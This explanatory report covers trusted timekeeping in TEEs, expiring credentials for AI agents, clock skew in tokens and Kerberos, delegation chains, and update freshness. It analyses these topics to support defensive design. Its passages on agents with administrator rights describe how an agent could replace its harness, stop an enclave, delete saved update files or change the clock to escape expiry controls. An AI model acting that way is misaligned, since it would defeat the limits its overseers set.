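TimeSeal, published in 2019, added a finer clock to Intel's service. Several programs inside the enclave count continuously to measure the time between Intel's one-second ticks. TimeSeal hides which one is keeping time, so the operating system cannot easily pause it. But the operating system still schedules all the programs and delivers Intel's readings.

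The original TimeSeal paper reported errors of only milliseconds under attack. For *Trusted Timing Services with TIMEGUARD*, Nasrullah and Anwar rebuilt TimeSeal on an ARM processor and measured average errors of at least 42 milliseconds when the operating system interfered with scheduling, and at least 163 milliseconds when it delayed messages. They were comparing TimeSeal with their own design and used different hardware from the original, so their results may not apply to it. Either error would be negligible for a five-minute token. A bigger drawback is that TimeSeal depends on the service Intel withdrew.

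T3E gets its time from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or firmware equivalent that keeps its own clock and signs its readings. At setup, the enclave gets the date from an outside time server and matches it to the TPM's clock. After that, it updates the time from the TPM. The operating system cannot forge or replay these readings, but it can hold them back. T3E therefore limits how many times the enclave may use each reading. At the limit, the enclave stops until a new reading arrives.

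Hamidy and colleagues calculate the limit as

maximum uses = average interval between TPM readings ÷ average time per operation

A TPM reading took an average of 30 to 402 milliseconds on three machines, depending on the machine and signature method. If readings arrive every 200 milliseconds and an operation takes 2 milliseconds, the limit is 100 operations per reading. If the next reading is late, a busy service reaches the limit within about 200 milliseconds and stalls, which users are likely to notice.

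A service with little activity gets much less protection. If the payment service checks three tokens a minute, it would take 33 minutes to use one reading 100 times. Its clock would stand still for that time, so a five-minute token could remain valid for more than half an hour. Hamidy and colleagues acknowledge that T3E may not suit such services. A lower limit on uses per reading would help, but if it is too low, the service stalls even when nobody is interfering.

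The TPM's clock can also be wrong. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that an attacker can misconfigure a TPM so that its clock runs up to 32.5 percent fast or slow. At the slow extreme, a five-minute token would last about 7 minutes and 24 seconds, and the clock would fall nearly eight hours behind each day until corrected.

### Enclaves that check each other

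*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) spreads timekeeping over enclaves on several machines. Each enclave keeps time with its processor's counter and uses an Intel feature to detect when the operating system has interrupted it. After an interruption the counter is no longer trustworthy, so the enclave gets the time from another enclave or, if that fails, from an outside time server.

In Triad, an enclave that asks the others for the time adopts the most advanced clock, so one host that makes its enclave's clock run fast can push the whole group's clocks ahead. Bettinger and colleagues designed TriHaRd to fix this weakness. Each TriHaRd enclave sets its clock from a time server, not from the other enclaves, and gives out the time only if enough of them agree with it. It repeats this check after every interruption it detects, and after 1.5 seconds if it has detected none.

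Without an attack, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within one millisecond of the reference on three cloud machines. Those machines lacked part of the feature for detecting interruptions, so Bettinger and colleagues simulated it. They tested attacks on a single server running three enclaves, one controlled by the attacker. An attack that slowed Triad's clock by 93 milliseconds per second would put it more than five and a half minutes behind after an hour, enough to double the life of a five-minute token. A comparable attack moved TriHaRd's clock by at most 0.13 milliseconds, but the affected enclave could provide timestamps only 60 percent of the time. When the attacker tried to make the clock run fast, the enclave stopped providing timestamps altogether. TriHaRd therefore turns a wrong clock into a detectable error, which lets a service fail closed.

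These results hold only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. That is a reasonable assumption if an intruder has taken over one server, but not if the threat is whoever runs all the machines, such as a hosting company or a customer running licensed software on their own hardware.

### Protected counters in confidential virtual machines

A TEE shields a confidential virtual machine from the hypervisor, but the hypervisor normally still controls the virtual machine's view of the timestamp counter by adding an offset to it and scaling its speed. Dadhania, an AMD engineer, explains in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (2023) that AMD's Secure TSC feature stops a malicious hypervisor from making time appear to run backwards or far too fast.

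According to *x86/sev* (Dadhania, 2025), which describes the Linux kernel change that added support for the feature, the virtual machine gets the counter's settings from a separate security processor over an encrypted channel. The hypervisor cannot change these settings after launch. If the hypervisor tries to intercept a reading of the counter, Linux should fail closed by shutting the virtual machine down (Dadhania, 2025).

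Some weaknesses remain inside the virtual machine. Dadhania notes in *x86/tsc* that the machine's users can switch from the protected counter to a clock that the hypervisor controls. Linux warns them but allows the change.

The protected counter can also be inaccurate without an attack. *x86/sev* (Dadhania, 2025) reports that the frequency given by Secure TSC typically differed from the true one by about 0.2 percent. Linux developers accepted a correction for this in July 2025. Uncorrected, the error adds up to nearly three minutes a day. It is also four times the largest speed correction ntpd can make, so ntpd could not remove it by adjusting the clock's speed alone.

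Intel's TDX puts a trusted software module between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The TDX specification, quoted on the Linux kernel mailing list, describes a virtual counter that starts at zero when the virtual machine is created and only goes up. The hypervisor chooses the counter's frequency at that point and, as Intel engineer Nakajima explained in 2023, cannot change the scaling afterwards. The module also checks the processor's underlying counter for changes each time the virtual machine resumes, according to the Linux kernel mailing list's *x86/tdx*.

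A virtual machine also needs the counter's frequency to convert the count into seconds. If it used a frequency twice the true value, its clock would run at half speed. *x86/tdx* (2026), a Linux change proposed on the Xen mailing list in August 2026, would make TDX virtual machines take the frequency from the trusted module "instead of potentially relying on a hypervisor-controlled" routine.

Neither counter supplies the date, so the virtual machine still needs a time server. With NTS, it can authenticate the server's reply and measure the round trip on a counter that the hypervisor cannot slow, so NTP's usual limit on the error from delay applies again. But NTS needs the date to check the server's certificate, and at start-up a virtual machine usually gets the date from the hypervisor. Roughtime avoids this dependence.

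The hypervisor can still pause the virtual machine between a clock reading and the payment that depends on it. Bettinger and colleagues also point out that shielding a whole virtual machine means trusting much more software than an enclave contains, which makes auditing harder.

### Should the application be inside the TEE?

Nasrullah and Anwar object that designs such as TimeSeal and T3E give trusted time only to programs inside the TEE. An application that needs trusted time therefore has to run there, even if it comes from an untrusted source, and could then endanger the sensitive code and data already in the TEE. Each added application also increases the amount of software that the TEE's users have to trust.

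One proposal would change the hardware so that every program can read trusted time. The processor would have a fixed-rate counter that no software could change. A separate processor, outside the operating system's control, would get the time from the network and publish the corrections in registers that other software could only read. Very precise clocks can help attackers infer secrets from how long operations take, so trusted firmware would control who could read the counter and how precisely.

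TIMEGUARD, their earlier prototype, works on existing ARM processors and has two modes. In the more secure mode, an application's request goes to trusted software without passing through the operating system, and the returned time is accurate to one microsecond. In the faster mode, the application reads the hardware counter directly while trusted software checks at intervals for tampering. In the comparison with TimeSeal, errors in this mode stayed below 12 milliseconds.

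The objection is strongest for ARM's TrustZone, where trusted applications share one protected area. It is weaker for SGX, which gives each application its own enclave, so one enclave cannot simply read another's memory. It is also weaker for a token check, which can run as a small program inside an enclave while the rest of the payment service stays outside.

An expiry check may need to run in the TEE anyway, because under a malicious operating system the attacker may be able to change the check's result without touching the clock. TIMEGUARD's security analysis assumes an attacker who wants to stay hidden and cannot analyse the application's code, but the hosting company's employee might be able to analyse it.

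More recent designs, though not direct replies to Nasrullah and Anwar, let outside programs use a protected clock. TriHaRd can give the time to an ordinary program in 7 to 28 microseconds, but the operating system can interfere with the answer once it leaves the enclave. *Trusted and Transparent Time-Stamping Through TEEs and Network Time Security* (Nießen and Paverd, 2026) describes a service that runs inside a TEE, signs and dates documents, and connects to a transparent set of secure time sources. Someone on another machine can check the signed date later, so neither the document's owner nor the person checking it has to run software in the TEE.

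### Agents with administrator rights

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, but an agent with administrator rights on the machine that enforces its limits controls that machine's clock, much as an untrusted operator does. Running the agent and its harness in one confidential virtual machine does not prevent this, because a confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the hypervisor, not from an administrator inside it.

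Moving the harness's check of the manager's approval into an enclave would protect the check itself, but the harness outside still has to act on the result, and an agent with administrator rights could replace the harness. The agent could also stop the enclave, since TEEs do not guarantee that the host will keep a program running. Stopping it would block refunds if every refund needs the enclave's permission, but would leave the agent's access in place if the enclave is supposed to withdraw that access at six o'clock.

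## Expiring credentials for AI agents

An enclave that is supposed to withdraw an agent's access at six o'clock can't do so if the agent stops the enclave first. Expiring credentials avoid this weakness. If an agent holds only a five-minute token and stops the issuer, it can't get another token, and its access ends within five minutes. However, this depends on the verifier's clock, which the verifier uses to check whether the token has expired.

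### What a token contains

The issuer, usually called an authorization server, signs the token. The agent's harness attaches it to each request, and the verifier checks the signature and the fields, normally without contacting the issuer. The JSON Web Token standard by Jones and colleagues gives short names to seven common fields. The refund agent's token might contain these:

| Field | Meaning | Refund agent's token |
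|---|---|---|
| iss | issuer | the shop's authorization server |
| sub | whom the token is about | the refund agent |
| aud | intended verifier | the payment service |
| iat | issued at | 12:00 |
| nbf | not before | 12:00 |
| exp | expiry | 12:05 |
| jti | unique identifier | a random string |

All seven claims are optional, and each application decides which ones it requires. A token without an expiry time is therefore well formed and never expires. A widely used Rust library, whose source code Materialize hosts, rejects such tokens by default.

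The standard permits leeway for the expiry and not-before times but mentions none for the issued-at time. If a verifier's clock is a few seconds slow, a new token may appear to have been issued in the future, and the standard doesn't specify how to handle this. A report to the maintainers of the OpenID Connect login standard, *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, describes the same gap in that standard.

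Developers have chosen different tolerances. The Rust library allows 60 seconds. A JavaScript library from Okta, a company that sells login services, allows 300 seconds when it checks ID tokens, which tell an application who has logged in. Okta's *The Effect of System Clock Skew on Authentication Flows* explains that this tolerance applies only to slow clocks. It also says that a clock more than 60 minutes fast triggers the error "The JWT was issued in the future". That claim is probably a mistake, because only a slow clock makes a token look as if it came from the future. An administrator who relied on the article could think a slow clock was fast.

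Microsoft adds clock tolerance when it issues tokens in SAML, an older format. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* describes an expiry time five minutes later than the configured lifetime would give. If the verifier allows another five minutes, the token lasts ten minutes longer than the administrator intended, even if every clock is correct.

The agent's clock matters when its harness signs a token of its own, for example to identify itself to the issuer. *Clock sync and FAPI2 baseline*, a discussion of a security profile for financial services, notes that such a token can fail if the client's clock is either slow or fast. A healthcare standard requires these tokens to expire no more than five minutes in the future. Zadok (2022), in *Should iat be required?*, pointed out that a verifier can't check this reliably when clocks disagree, but can subtract the issued-at time from the expiry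 time without using a clock. This confirms only the lifetime that the client wrote down, so a token from a client whose clock is a day fast would pass and, like an approval recorded on a fast clock, could stay valid for about a day.

### Kerberos and its five minutes

Kerberos, the login system that Liskov used as an example, dealt with many of the same problems decades earlier. A user logs in once, receives a ticket-granting ticket and uses it to get tickets for individual servers. With each server ticket, the client sends an authenticator, a short encrypted message that contains the current time. The server refuses the authenticator if its time differs from the server's clock by more than a set tolerance, usually about five minutes (Neuman, 2005, *Kerberos V5*).

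This tolerance limits how much the server has to store. To detect replays, the server keeps a list of recent authenticators and refuses any repeats. It can delete entries older than the tolerance because the time check will refuse those messages anyway. If someone then sets the server's clock back, an old message can pass both checks. A server that keeps no list is open to replay even with a correct clock. *Loosely Synchronized Clocks in Kerberos*, a 1998 student report, warned that an attacker could copy an authenticator and resend it within the permitted few minutes.

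Neuman requires any network protocol that sets the clocks in a Kerberos installation to be secure against attackers. Ten years later, Malhotra and colleagues found that hardly anyone used NTP's authentication, so some installations probably did not meet this requirement.

A thief can use a stolen long-lived ticket for a long time, but a client that keeps requesting short-lived ones needs constant access to its secret key, which Neuman considers an even greater risk. Kerberos therefore offers renewable tickets with two expiry times, for example an hour for the current ticket and a day for renewals. At each renewal, the issuer can check whether anyone has reported the ticket stolen.

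### Tokens for agents in 2026

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network services company Cloudflare, applies similar ideas to agents. Each agent gets a credential for one task, which expires when the task ends or sooner. In one example, an agent may read three database tables "for the next ten minutes". Renewal can't extend the task beyond its maximum lifetime. The credential works only with a private key that the harness holds and the model never receives, so a copied token is useless by itself. Silverlock argues for short lifetimes because long-lived credentials outlast the work and remain in memory, logs and settings, where someone can find and reuse them.

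Okta requires agent tokens to have a lifetime of at least five minutes. The only reason it gives is that the limit applies to its whole platform. Its support article doesn't mention clocks, so there is no evidence that Okta chose five minutes to allow for clock error. Okta plans to lower the minimum for agents. For now, a customer who shortens the lifetime of agent tokens also shortens it for every other client of the same authorization server.

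*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, sets credential lifetimes according to risk. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a service. Cruz recommends that verifiers tolerate clock differences of up to five minutes and forbids tolerating more. The last column of this table adds those five minutes to the recommended lifetime.

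| Permitted action | Recommended lifetime | Maximum lifetime | Recommended lifetime with full leeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public data | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Read internal data | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Write, low risk | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Write, high risk | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Execute or delete | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

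The leeway of up to five minutes hardly affects tokens for reading public data, but it can double the life of tokens for the most dangerous actions. Cruz also recommends that a token derived from another last half as long. A token derived from a five-minute token would last two and a half minutes, but the full leeway would extend that to seven and a half, three times its stated life. Verifiers with properly synchronized clocks could allow only a few seconds of leeway, but the draft doesn't reduce the leeway for short-lived tokens.

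Cruz's proposal is an individual draft with no official standing, and it expired on August 6, 2026. AAuth, another IETF draft, was still a work in progress when version 09 appeared in July. Silverlock suggests AAuth could supply part of the Agent Access Model, including an identity for each running agent.

### Delegation and differing clocks

Agents often pass part of their authority to other agents, and designers try to ensure that the delegated permission does not outlast the original. In Kerberos, a new ticket expires at the earliest of three times: the end time the client requested, the end time of the ticket-granting ticket, and the start time of the ticket-granting ticket plus the longest lifetime that local policy allows. Cruz requires a derived token to carry less authority than its parent, but a shorter lifetime is only one of several ways to meet that requirement.

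*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* is stricter. It records a start time and a finite time-to-live for each delegation, and a child's time-to-live may not exceed its parent's. This rule compares only durations, so by itself it does not stop a child from outlasting its parent. For example, if a ten-minute permission starts at 12:00 and its holder delegates it at 12:08 for ten minutes, the child permission expires at 12:18, eight minutes after its parent.

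The architecture closes this gap by removing expired permissions from every link in the chain when it checks an action. It then allows only what every link still permits. The parent's permission expires at 12:10, so the child can't use it after that. This works only if the verifier sees the whole chain. According to the architecture's description, existing systems typically keep only the most recent caller. In that case, the issuer has to limit the end time of the child's permission, as Kerberos does. Long tasks continue through repeated renewals, each of which leaves a record.

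Even correctly limited end times do not hold in practice if verifiers' clocks disagree. Suppose the shop's planning agent reads the order database and delegates a refund to the refund agent, which asks an email agent to notify the customer. Each token expires before its parent. Each verifier allows one minute of leeway, and the tokens have no not-before times.

| Token | Issued | Expires | Verifier's clock | Accepted until | Stated lifetime | Actual lifetime |
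|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | 12:00 | 12:10 | order database, 2 minutes fast | 12:09 | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Refund agent | 12:01 | 12:08 | payment service, correct | 12:09 | 7 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Email agent | 12:02 | 12:05 | email service, 10 minutes slow | 12:16 | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

The email agent's token should expire first, but it expires seven minutes after the planning agent's. Every issuer followed the rule, and an auditor who read only the tokens would find nothing wrong.

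With equal leeway, a child's token stops working no later than its parent's only if

parent's expiry − child's expiry ≥ *e*ₚ − *e*꜀

where *e*ₚ and *e*꜀ are the clock offsets of the verifiers that check the parent's and the child's tokens. The planning and email tokens expire five minutes apart, but the offsets, +2 and −10 minutes, differ by 12.

If the email service checked all three tokens against its own clock, they would expire in the right order, because the same error would affect each one. This would not correct their lifetimes, so the email agent's token would still work until 12:16.

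### Short lifetimes make clock errors matter more

Okta's *What is the lifetime of the JWT tokens* gives default lifetimes of 60 minutes for an access token and 90 days for a refresh token, which a client uses to get new access tokens. According to Okta's *OpenID Connect & OAuth 2.0*, customers who configure their own authorization server can set access tokens to last between five minutes and 24 hours. The table shows how a ten-minute clock error would affect credentials with these lifetimes if the verifier allowed no leeway.

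| Lifetime | Error as a share of lifetime | Accepted for, clock 10 minutes slow | Accepted for, clock 10 minutes fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 200% | 15 minutes | never |
| 60 minutes | 17% | 70 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 24 hours | 0.7% | 24 hours 10 minutes | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| 90 days | 0.008% | 90 days 10 minutes | 10 minutes short of 90 days |

Short-lived credentials still protect much better against theft, even though a slow clock extends their lifetimes by a larger percentage. The clock error adds the same ten minutes in every row. Someone who steals the five-minute token as soon as it is issued can use it for 15 minutes, while the 90-day credential would remain useful for about 8,640 times as long.

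Short-lived credentials fail more easily when a clock is fast, as the last column shows. These failures put pressure on administrators to lengthen the lifetime or the leeway, and either change still weakens the control after someone corrects the clock.

Few agent designs discuss this dependence in detail. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a research report from September, states it openly. In this design, an issuer approves one exact action, such as writing a particular file to a particular place, and signs a short-lived pass for it. Just before the action, a local gate checks that the request matches the pass and that the pass has not expired or been used before. Wang's argument that the earlier approval still holds at that point assumes trusted clocks. The limitations section adds that "clock trust and permitted skew must be specified" as part of a deployment's policy.

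ZeroGate doesn't prescribe a tolerance or a time source, so each operator has to choose them. A policy for the refund agent would need to specify which machine's clock is used to check expiry, how that machine gets the time, how large an error is allowed and what happens if the error is larger. Wang recommends that buyers test how the system handles clock anomalies before relying on it.

Preparing passes early makes it harder to choose their lifetime. In Wang's cloud tests with 32 workers, 95 percent of final checks took less than about 10 milliseconds when the pass was prepared in advance, compared with 334 milliseconds when the worker requested approval at the last moment. But prepared actions took longer from start to finish, because the passes sat unused before the action was due. A pass with a short lifetime may expire during that wait, while a longer lifetime gives a thief more time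 to use it.

### When the reason for a permission ends first

A token can also stay valid for too long when every clock is right. Suppose a customer withdraws a refund request at 12:01, but the refund agent's token doesn't expire until 12:05. The payment service may still pay the refund until then, or for longer if its clock is slow. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, uses the term "ghost execution" for cases where valid credentials continue to authorize actions after their purpose has ended. It argues that a permission should end when its justification does, and treats a fixed lifetime as a practical limit on the damage rather than a replacement for revocation.

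Silverlock's model can reduce an agent's authority during a task. In one example, an agent that compares financial records may at first contact a payment processor and its support desk. When the agent requests a confidential report, the system closes both routes before releasing the report. Every component that enforces the restriction must first confirm it. A single missing confirmation blocks the report, so a fault in any component can stop legitimate work. Events that nobody listed in advance, such as a customer changing their mind, don't trigger the restriction.

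Revocation cancels a token before it expires. Cruz's draft gives the issuer 30 seconds to notify the verifiers and the verifiers another 30 to act. If the shop revoked the refund agent's token at 12:01, the payment service would have to refuse it by 12:02, whatever its clock showed. This requires the issuer to maintain a connection to every verifier and each verifier to store the cancellations. A payment could still go through during those 60 seconds.

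Wang points out that a disconnected verifier cannot distinguish a valid token from one that the issuer has revoked. It can proceed despite the risk that its information is outdated, refuse requests until the connection returns, or rely on a separate guarantee about how old its information may be. Kerberos uses the first approach. Its issuer checks a list of stolen tickets before renewing or granting a ticket, but server tickets that the thief already holds work until they expire. Neuman suggests that the list could consist of a range of issue times, in which case an error in the issuer's clock could put a stolen ticket outside the range.

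With introspection, the verifier checks with the issuer whether a token is still active. If the payment service does this before every refund, it detects a cancellation at once and can rely on the issuer's clock instead of its own. However, a cancellation can still arrive between the issuer's response and the payment. The payment service also loses the speed advantage that Liskov saw in clocks. If the issuer is down, the service has to stop paying refunds or accept tokens without confirming that they are still active.

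Server-issued nonces deal with differences between the client's clock and the server's. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* describes a client that signs a short proof for each request with the private key tied to its token. The proof includes its creation time, and the server accepts it for only seconds or minutes. Someone who controls the client can write future times into proofs and save them for later. The standard gives the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and copies them to another machine.

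To prevent this, the server can send an unpredictable nonce that contains the server's current time and require the client to include it in the next proof. The server then compares two readings of its own clock, so the client's clock no longer matters. Curity's *DPoP and Nonces* describes a commercial server that offers this option to reduce problems with clock differences. The server may still misjudge the proof's age if its clock jumps between the two readings.

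Nonces can add a round trip, because the server may reject a request and demand a new nonce. It can avoid this by attaching the next nonce to a successful reply. The standard also warns of difficulties for clients on unreliable networks. The nonce limits only the age of the proof, so if the payment service's clock is ten minutes slow, it will still accept the refund agent's token for ten minutes after it expires, provided the harness sends a fresh proof with it.

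## Freshness in software updates and attestation

A digital signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is still current. If the shop lowers the refund agent's limit from $500 to $100, the signed policy with the old limit still passes a signature check. The harness therefore also needs evidence that the policy is fresh, meaning that it is recent and that nobody has replayed it or held back a newer one.

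### Timestamps, nonces and counters

With a timestamp, the signer records the time of signing, and the verifier subtracts it from its own clock reading to get the statement's age. This age is correct only if the two clocks agree. With a nonce, as in Roughtime, the signature covers a random value from the verifier, so it must be newer than that value. The clocks need not agree, but the signer has to be online to answer. With a counter, the signer numbers each statement, and the verifier rejects any number lower than the highest it has seen. This works without clocks or a live exchange, but the verifier has to remember the highest number. A counter shows that version 42 came after version 41, but not how old version 42 is or whether version 43 exists.

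The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, RFC 9334, compares similar options for remote attestation, in which a machine sends signed evidence of the software it is running. Before accepting a call, the payment service could, for example, require evidence that nobody has altered the harness.

To check timestamped evidence, the verifier tests whether

time of check − time of signing < threshold

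The threshold has to include leeway for clock differences. If evidence should be at most 60 seconds old and the signer's and verifier's clocks may differ by 30 seconds, the threshold has to be 90 seconds, or the verifier will sometimes refuse good evidence. But with that threshold, if the signer's clock is 30 seconds ahead of the verifier's, evidence passes until it is 120 seconds old.

With a nonce, the verifier uses its own clock to measure the time since it sent the nonce. This requires an extra round trip, and the verifier has to store each nonce until the reply arrives. A nonce also shows only that the signature is recent. The machine may have recorded the signed value hours earlier, at start-up. It can report how long it has held the value, but then the verifier has to trust the machine's timing. Despite these drawbacks, nonces are the usual method in current attestation technology,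 according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus et al., 2026), a draft standard for supplying nonces to devices that request certificates.

The architecture's third option is the epoch ID, an identifier that a central distributor periodically sends to all participants. A machine includes the latest one in its evidence, and the verifier checks that it matches one it received recently. Only the distributor needs a clock. However, an attacker who can tamper with the identifiers can hold all participants in one period forever, "effectively freezing time". Authenticating the identifiers prevents tampering, and participants can detect missing or reordered ones, but an attacker can still delay them. A verifier that receives its identifiers late may accept evidence from before an attacker took over the machine.

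| Method | Needs | Shows | Does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | clocks that agree | how old the statement is | its true age, if the clocks disagree |
| Nonce | a live exchange | that the signature is newer than the request | how old the signed facts are |
| Counter | memory of the last number | which statement came first | age, or whether a newer statement exists |
| Epoch ID | timely messages from a distributor | that the statement belongs to a recent period | delay in the distributor's messages |

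Designers can combine these methods. For example, two machines with trustworthy but unsynchronized clocks can use one nonce exchange to measure the difference between the clocks, then use timestamps from then on.

### The Update Framework

Software repositories can't easily use nonces. They give the same files to every client, often through mirrors, which are copies that other organizations host and that hold no signing keys. A nonce would require a signing key to answer each client separately. The Update Framework (TUF), a published design for securing software updates, uses version numbers and expiry dates instead. A TUF repository has four main signed files:

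- The root file lists the keys that clients should trust for the other files.
- The targets file lists the available downloads and their hashes.
- The snapshot file lists the current version of every targets file, so that an attacker cannot combine files from different dates.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. An automated process signs a new one frequently, each with an expiry date.

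The Update Framework's *Security* distinguishes two ways to keep a client on old software. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers files older than those the client has already seen. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps offering files the client already has, so the client never detects that newer ones exist.

Suppose the shop distributes the refund policy through TUF. The shop publishes timestamp file 41 on Monday at 09:00, and the file expires on Tuesday at 09:00. At 15:00 on Monday the shop lowers the refund limit and publishes timestamp file 42. An attacker on the network withholds file 42 and keeps sending file 41.

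A harness that has already received file 42 rejects file 41 by comparing their version numbers, so this check doesn't depend on its clock. If the latest file it has received is 41 and it gets 41 again, TUF ends the update without an error, because an equal version number usually means that nothing has changed. The harness can then detect the freeze only by checking the file's expiry date against its clock.

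| Harness's clock | File 41 appears current until |
|---|---|
| Correct | Tuesday 09:00 |
| 2 days slow | Thursday 09:00 |
| Stopped on Monday at noon | no end |
| 1 day fast | never appears current |

With a stopped clock, the harness finds valid signatures, a matching version number, no error and no update, just as it would in a week when the shop changed nothing, so the agent keeps its $500 limit. A slow clock does no harm here if nobody interferes with the network, because file 42 arrives and has a higher number. The fault can therefore go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

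Even a correct clock helps only if the client checks the expiry date of the copy it already holds. Under the specification, the client first compares version numbers and stops if they are equal, before checking whether the new timestamp file has expired. A client that followed those steps literally would detect this freeze only when the root file expired, which could be much later. The specification also requires clients to detect that they can't update, so a developer has to add the missing check.

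Expiry also causes failures without an attack. On January 29, 2025, Attila-SWE (2025) reported that the website software Joomla refused to update from version 5.2.2 to 5.2.3 because its TUF timestamp file had expired at 01:01 UTC that day. Joomla's maintainers fixed the problem by the afternoon. Another user reported the same error on June 13, 2026. In both cases the clients correctly refused to update, and people noticed within a day. A site whose clock was a day behind would have accepted the expired file and updated normally.

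### Debian's checks on release dates

Debian Linux developers discussed the dependence on clocks when they planned an expiry date for the release files that apt, Debian's package installer, downloads. A participant in the mailing list thread *Bug#499897* (2008) objected that users typically had no secure time source. In *Pre-approval for apt 0.7.21* (2009), Weimer pointed out that an attacker could send the client false time over NTP. Participants in both threads considered refusing any release file whose expiry date was earlier than the previous file's, which would use the date as a counter. The 2008 participant warned that if Debian once published an expiry date in 2038 by mistake, clients would refuse every later file with a normal date.

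Debian adopted the expiry check and turned it on by default. According to the documentation added in *apt.git/blobdiff*, the check depends on the user's system having the correct time.

Apt later began to refuse release files dated in the future as well. Debian's *Check that Date of Release file is not in the future* explains that this stops an attacker from preparing a future repository that clients would accept as an update. The check also exposes some slow clocks, because a new release file then appears to come from the future. Julian (2018), in *APT Date verification*, warned that installations on devices with inaccurate clocks might start to fail. In *in apt update... release is Expired*, a user of the Debian-based system PureOS could not apply updates because apt reported that the release file was "not valid yet" and would not be for almost seven hours. The error disappeared within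 about half an hour, and a developer who investigated found nothing unusual in the archive.

As with a token's not-before time, the future-date check doesn't reveal a slow clock if an attacker keeps sending an old file. If the clock is 30 days slow and the attacker supplies a release file from 30 days ago, the file looks current. Administrators can turn off the future-date check if it blocks their updates, but Debian confirms that the same setting also disables the expiry check, which helps prevent old files from being accepted unnoticed.

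### Policies, revocation lists and tools for agents

TUF works with any kind of file, so it could distribute an agent's policies, lists of revoked tokens or tools. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1* already relies on TUF for expiry and rollback protection when Morphir's command-line program downloads developer tools. An AI agent's harness that used TUF would make the same comparisons, although none of these sources describes an agent harness.

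The effect of a freeze depends on which file is out of date. The agent may run an old tool that has a known vulnerability. If the revocation list is old, the payment service may accept a token that the shop has cancelled, and every signature involved is genuine.

The version check also needs the last timestamp file to survive restarts. If the shop runs the harness in a new container for each session and doesn't save that file, the harness has no earlier version number to compare against. An attacker can then offer any old file that hasn't expired, so expiry is the only protection left against rollback and freeze attacks. An agent with administrator rights on the machine could defeat both the version check and the expiry check by deleting the saved file and changing the clock.

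A saved record can also block genuine updates. In a fast-forward attack, someone who has compromised the repository publishes a very high version number, and clients then refuse genuine files with lower numbers. The GPS receivers that accepted a false future date got stuck in the same way. TUF lets clients recover without an engineer visiting each machine. When the repository replaces its timestamp or snapshot keys, clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files and start again.

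### When a late decision looks like a stale one

Fresh evidence is useful only if the decision based on it arrives in time. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside unit for a green light. The vehicle and intersection were simulated, but the security equipment was real, including a microcontroller for the vehicle and a roadside computer with a TPM. The roadside unit attested its software every two seconds and used the latest result when a request arrived.

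The system either permits a request or refuses it for one of three reasons: the software has failed its integrity check, the evidence is stale, or the decision is late. If the evidence is stale and the decision is late, the system reports only the stale evidence.

Let *D* be the time available for the decision, *L* the time it takes and *F* the greatest age at which the system accepts evidence. Let *h* be the age of the evidence when the request arrives. By the time of the decision, the evidence is *h* + *L* old. A decision is late if *L* > *D*. If *F* is no larger than *D*, then for every late decision

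*h* + *L* ≥ *L* > *D* ≥ *F*

The evidence is therefore always too old as well, and the system never reports a late decision.

For a vehicle travelling at 110 km/h that makes its request 20 metres away, *D* is 654.5 milliseconds. The table shows what the system would report if the decision took 700 milliseconds.

| Age of evidence at request | Age at decision | Reported if *F* = 654.5 ms | Reported if *F* = 1,000 ms |
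|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 700 ms | stale | late |
| 200 ms | 900 ms | stale | late |
| 500 ms | 1,200 ms | stale | stale |

An operator who saw only "stale" might make the roadside unit attest more often, but that would not help because the decision is too slow even with brand-new evidence. Setting the evidence age limit above *D* lets some late decisions, but not all, show up as late. Asking for new evidence after each request arrives removes the problem, since the evidence can then be newer than the request.

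Nikou and colleagues used the inequality to prove this effect but did not observe it. The slowest of their 50 decisions without heavy network traffic took 624.2 milliseconds, less than the smallest time budget they considered. With heavy traffic, the slowest of seven decisions took 656.2 milliseconds, just over that budget.

They also calculated how far away the vehicle would have to be when it made its request, using a decision time that 95 percent of the 50 runs met. At 110 km/h, it would need 17 metres if the evidence was new, 78 metres if it was two seconds old, and 323 metres if it was ten seconds old, the longest gap the equipment allowed. Across 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, the system could meet its requirements in 46 with attestation every two seconds but in only 24 with attestation every ten. These results are optimistic because a real traffic light also needs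 time to change. They calculated the ages from the attestation interval because the equipment recorded the time of its last attestation only to the second.

If that time was unavailable, the roadside unit recorded it as missing. Filling in the current time instead would have silently made the evidence appear zero seconds old, even if the clock was correct.

The inequality also applies to stored approvals. Suppose the harness accepts a manager's standing approval for up to ten minutes and must complete each refund within ten minutes of the agent's request. If the manager approved before the request, every refund that misses its deadline also has an expired approval. The log will show the expired approval as the cause, even if a slow payment service caused the delay.

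### Logical clocks

Some recent agent designs avoid wall clocks for part of this work. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Exchange Protocol, through which agents with different owners find each other and share information. The protocol orders its records with a Lamport-style logical clock, which counts events instead of seconds.

Each agent keeps a number and raises it by one for every event of its own. When it receives a message with another agent's number, it takes the larger of the two and adds one:

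new value = max(own value, received value) + 1

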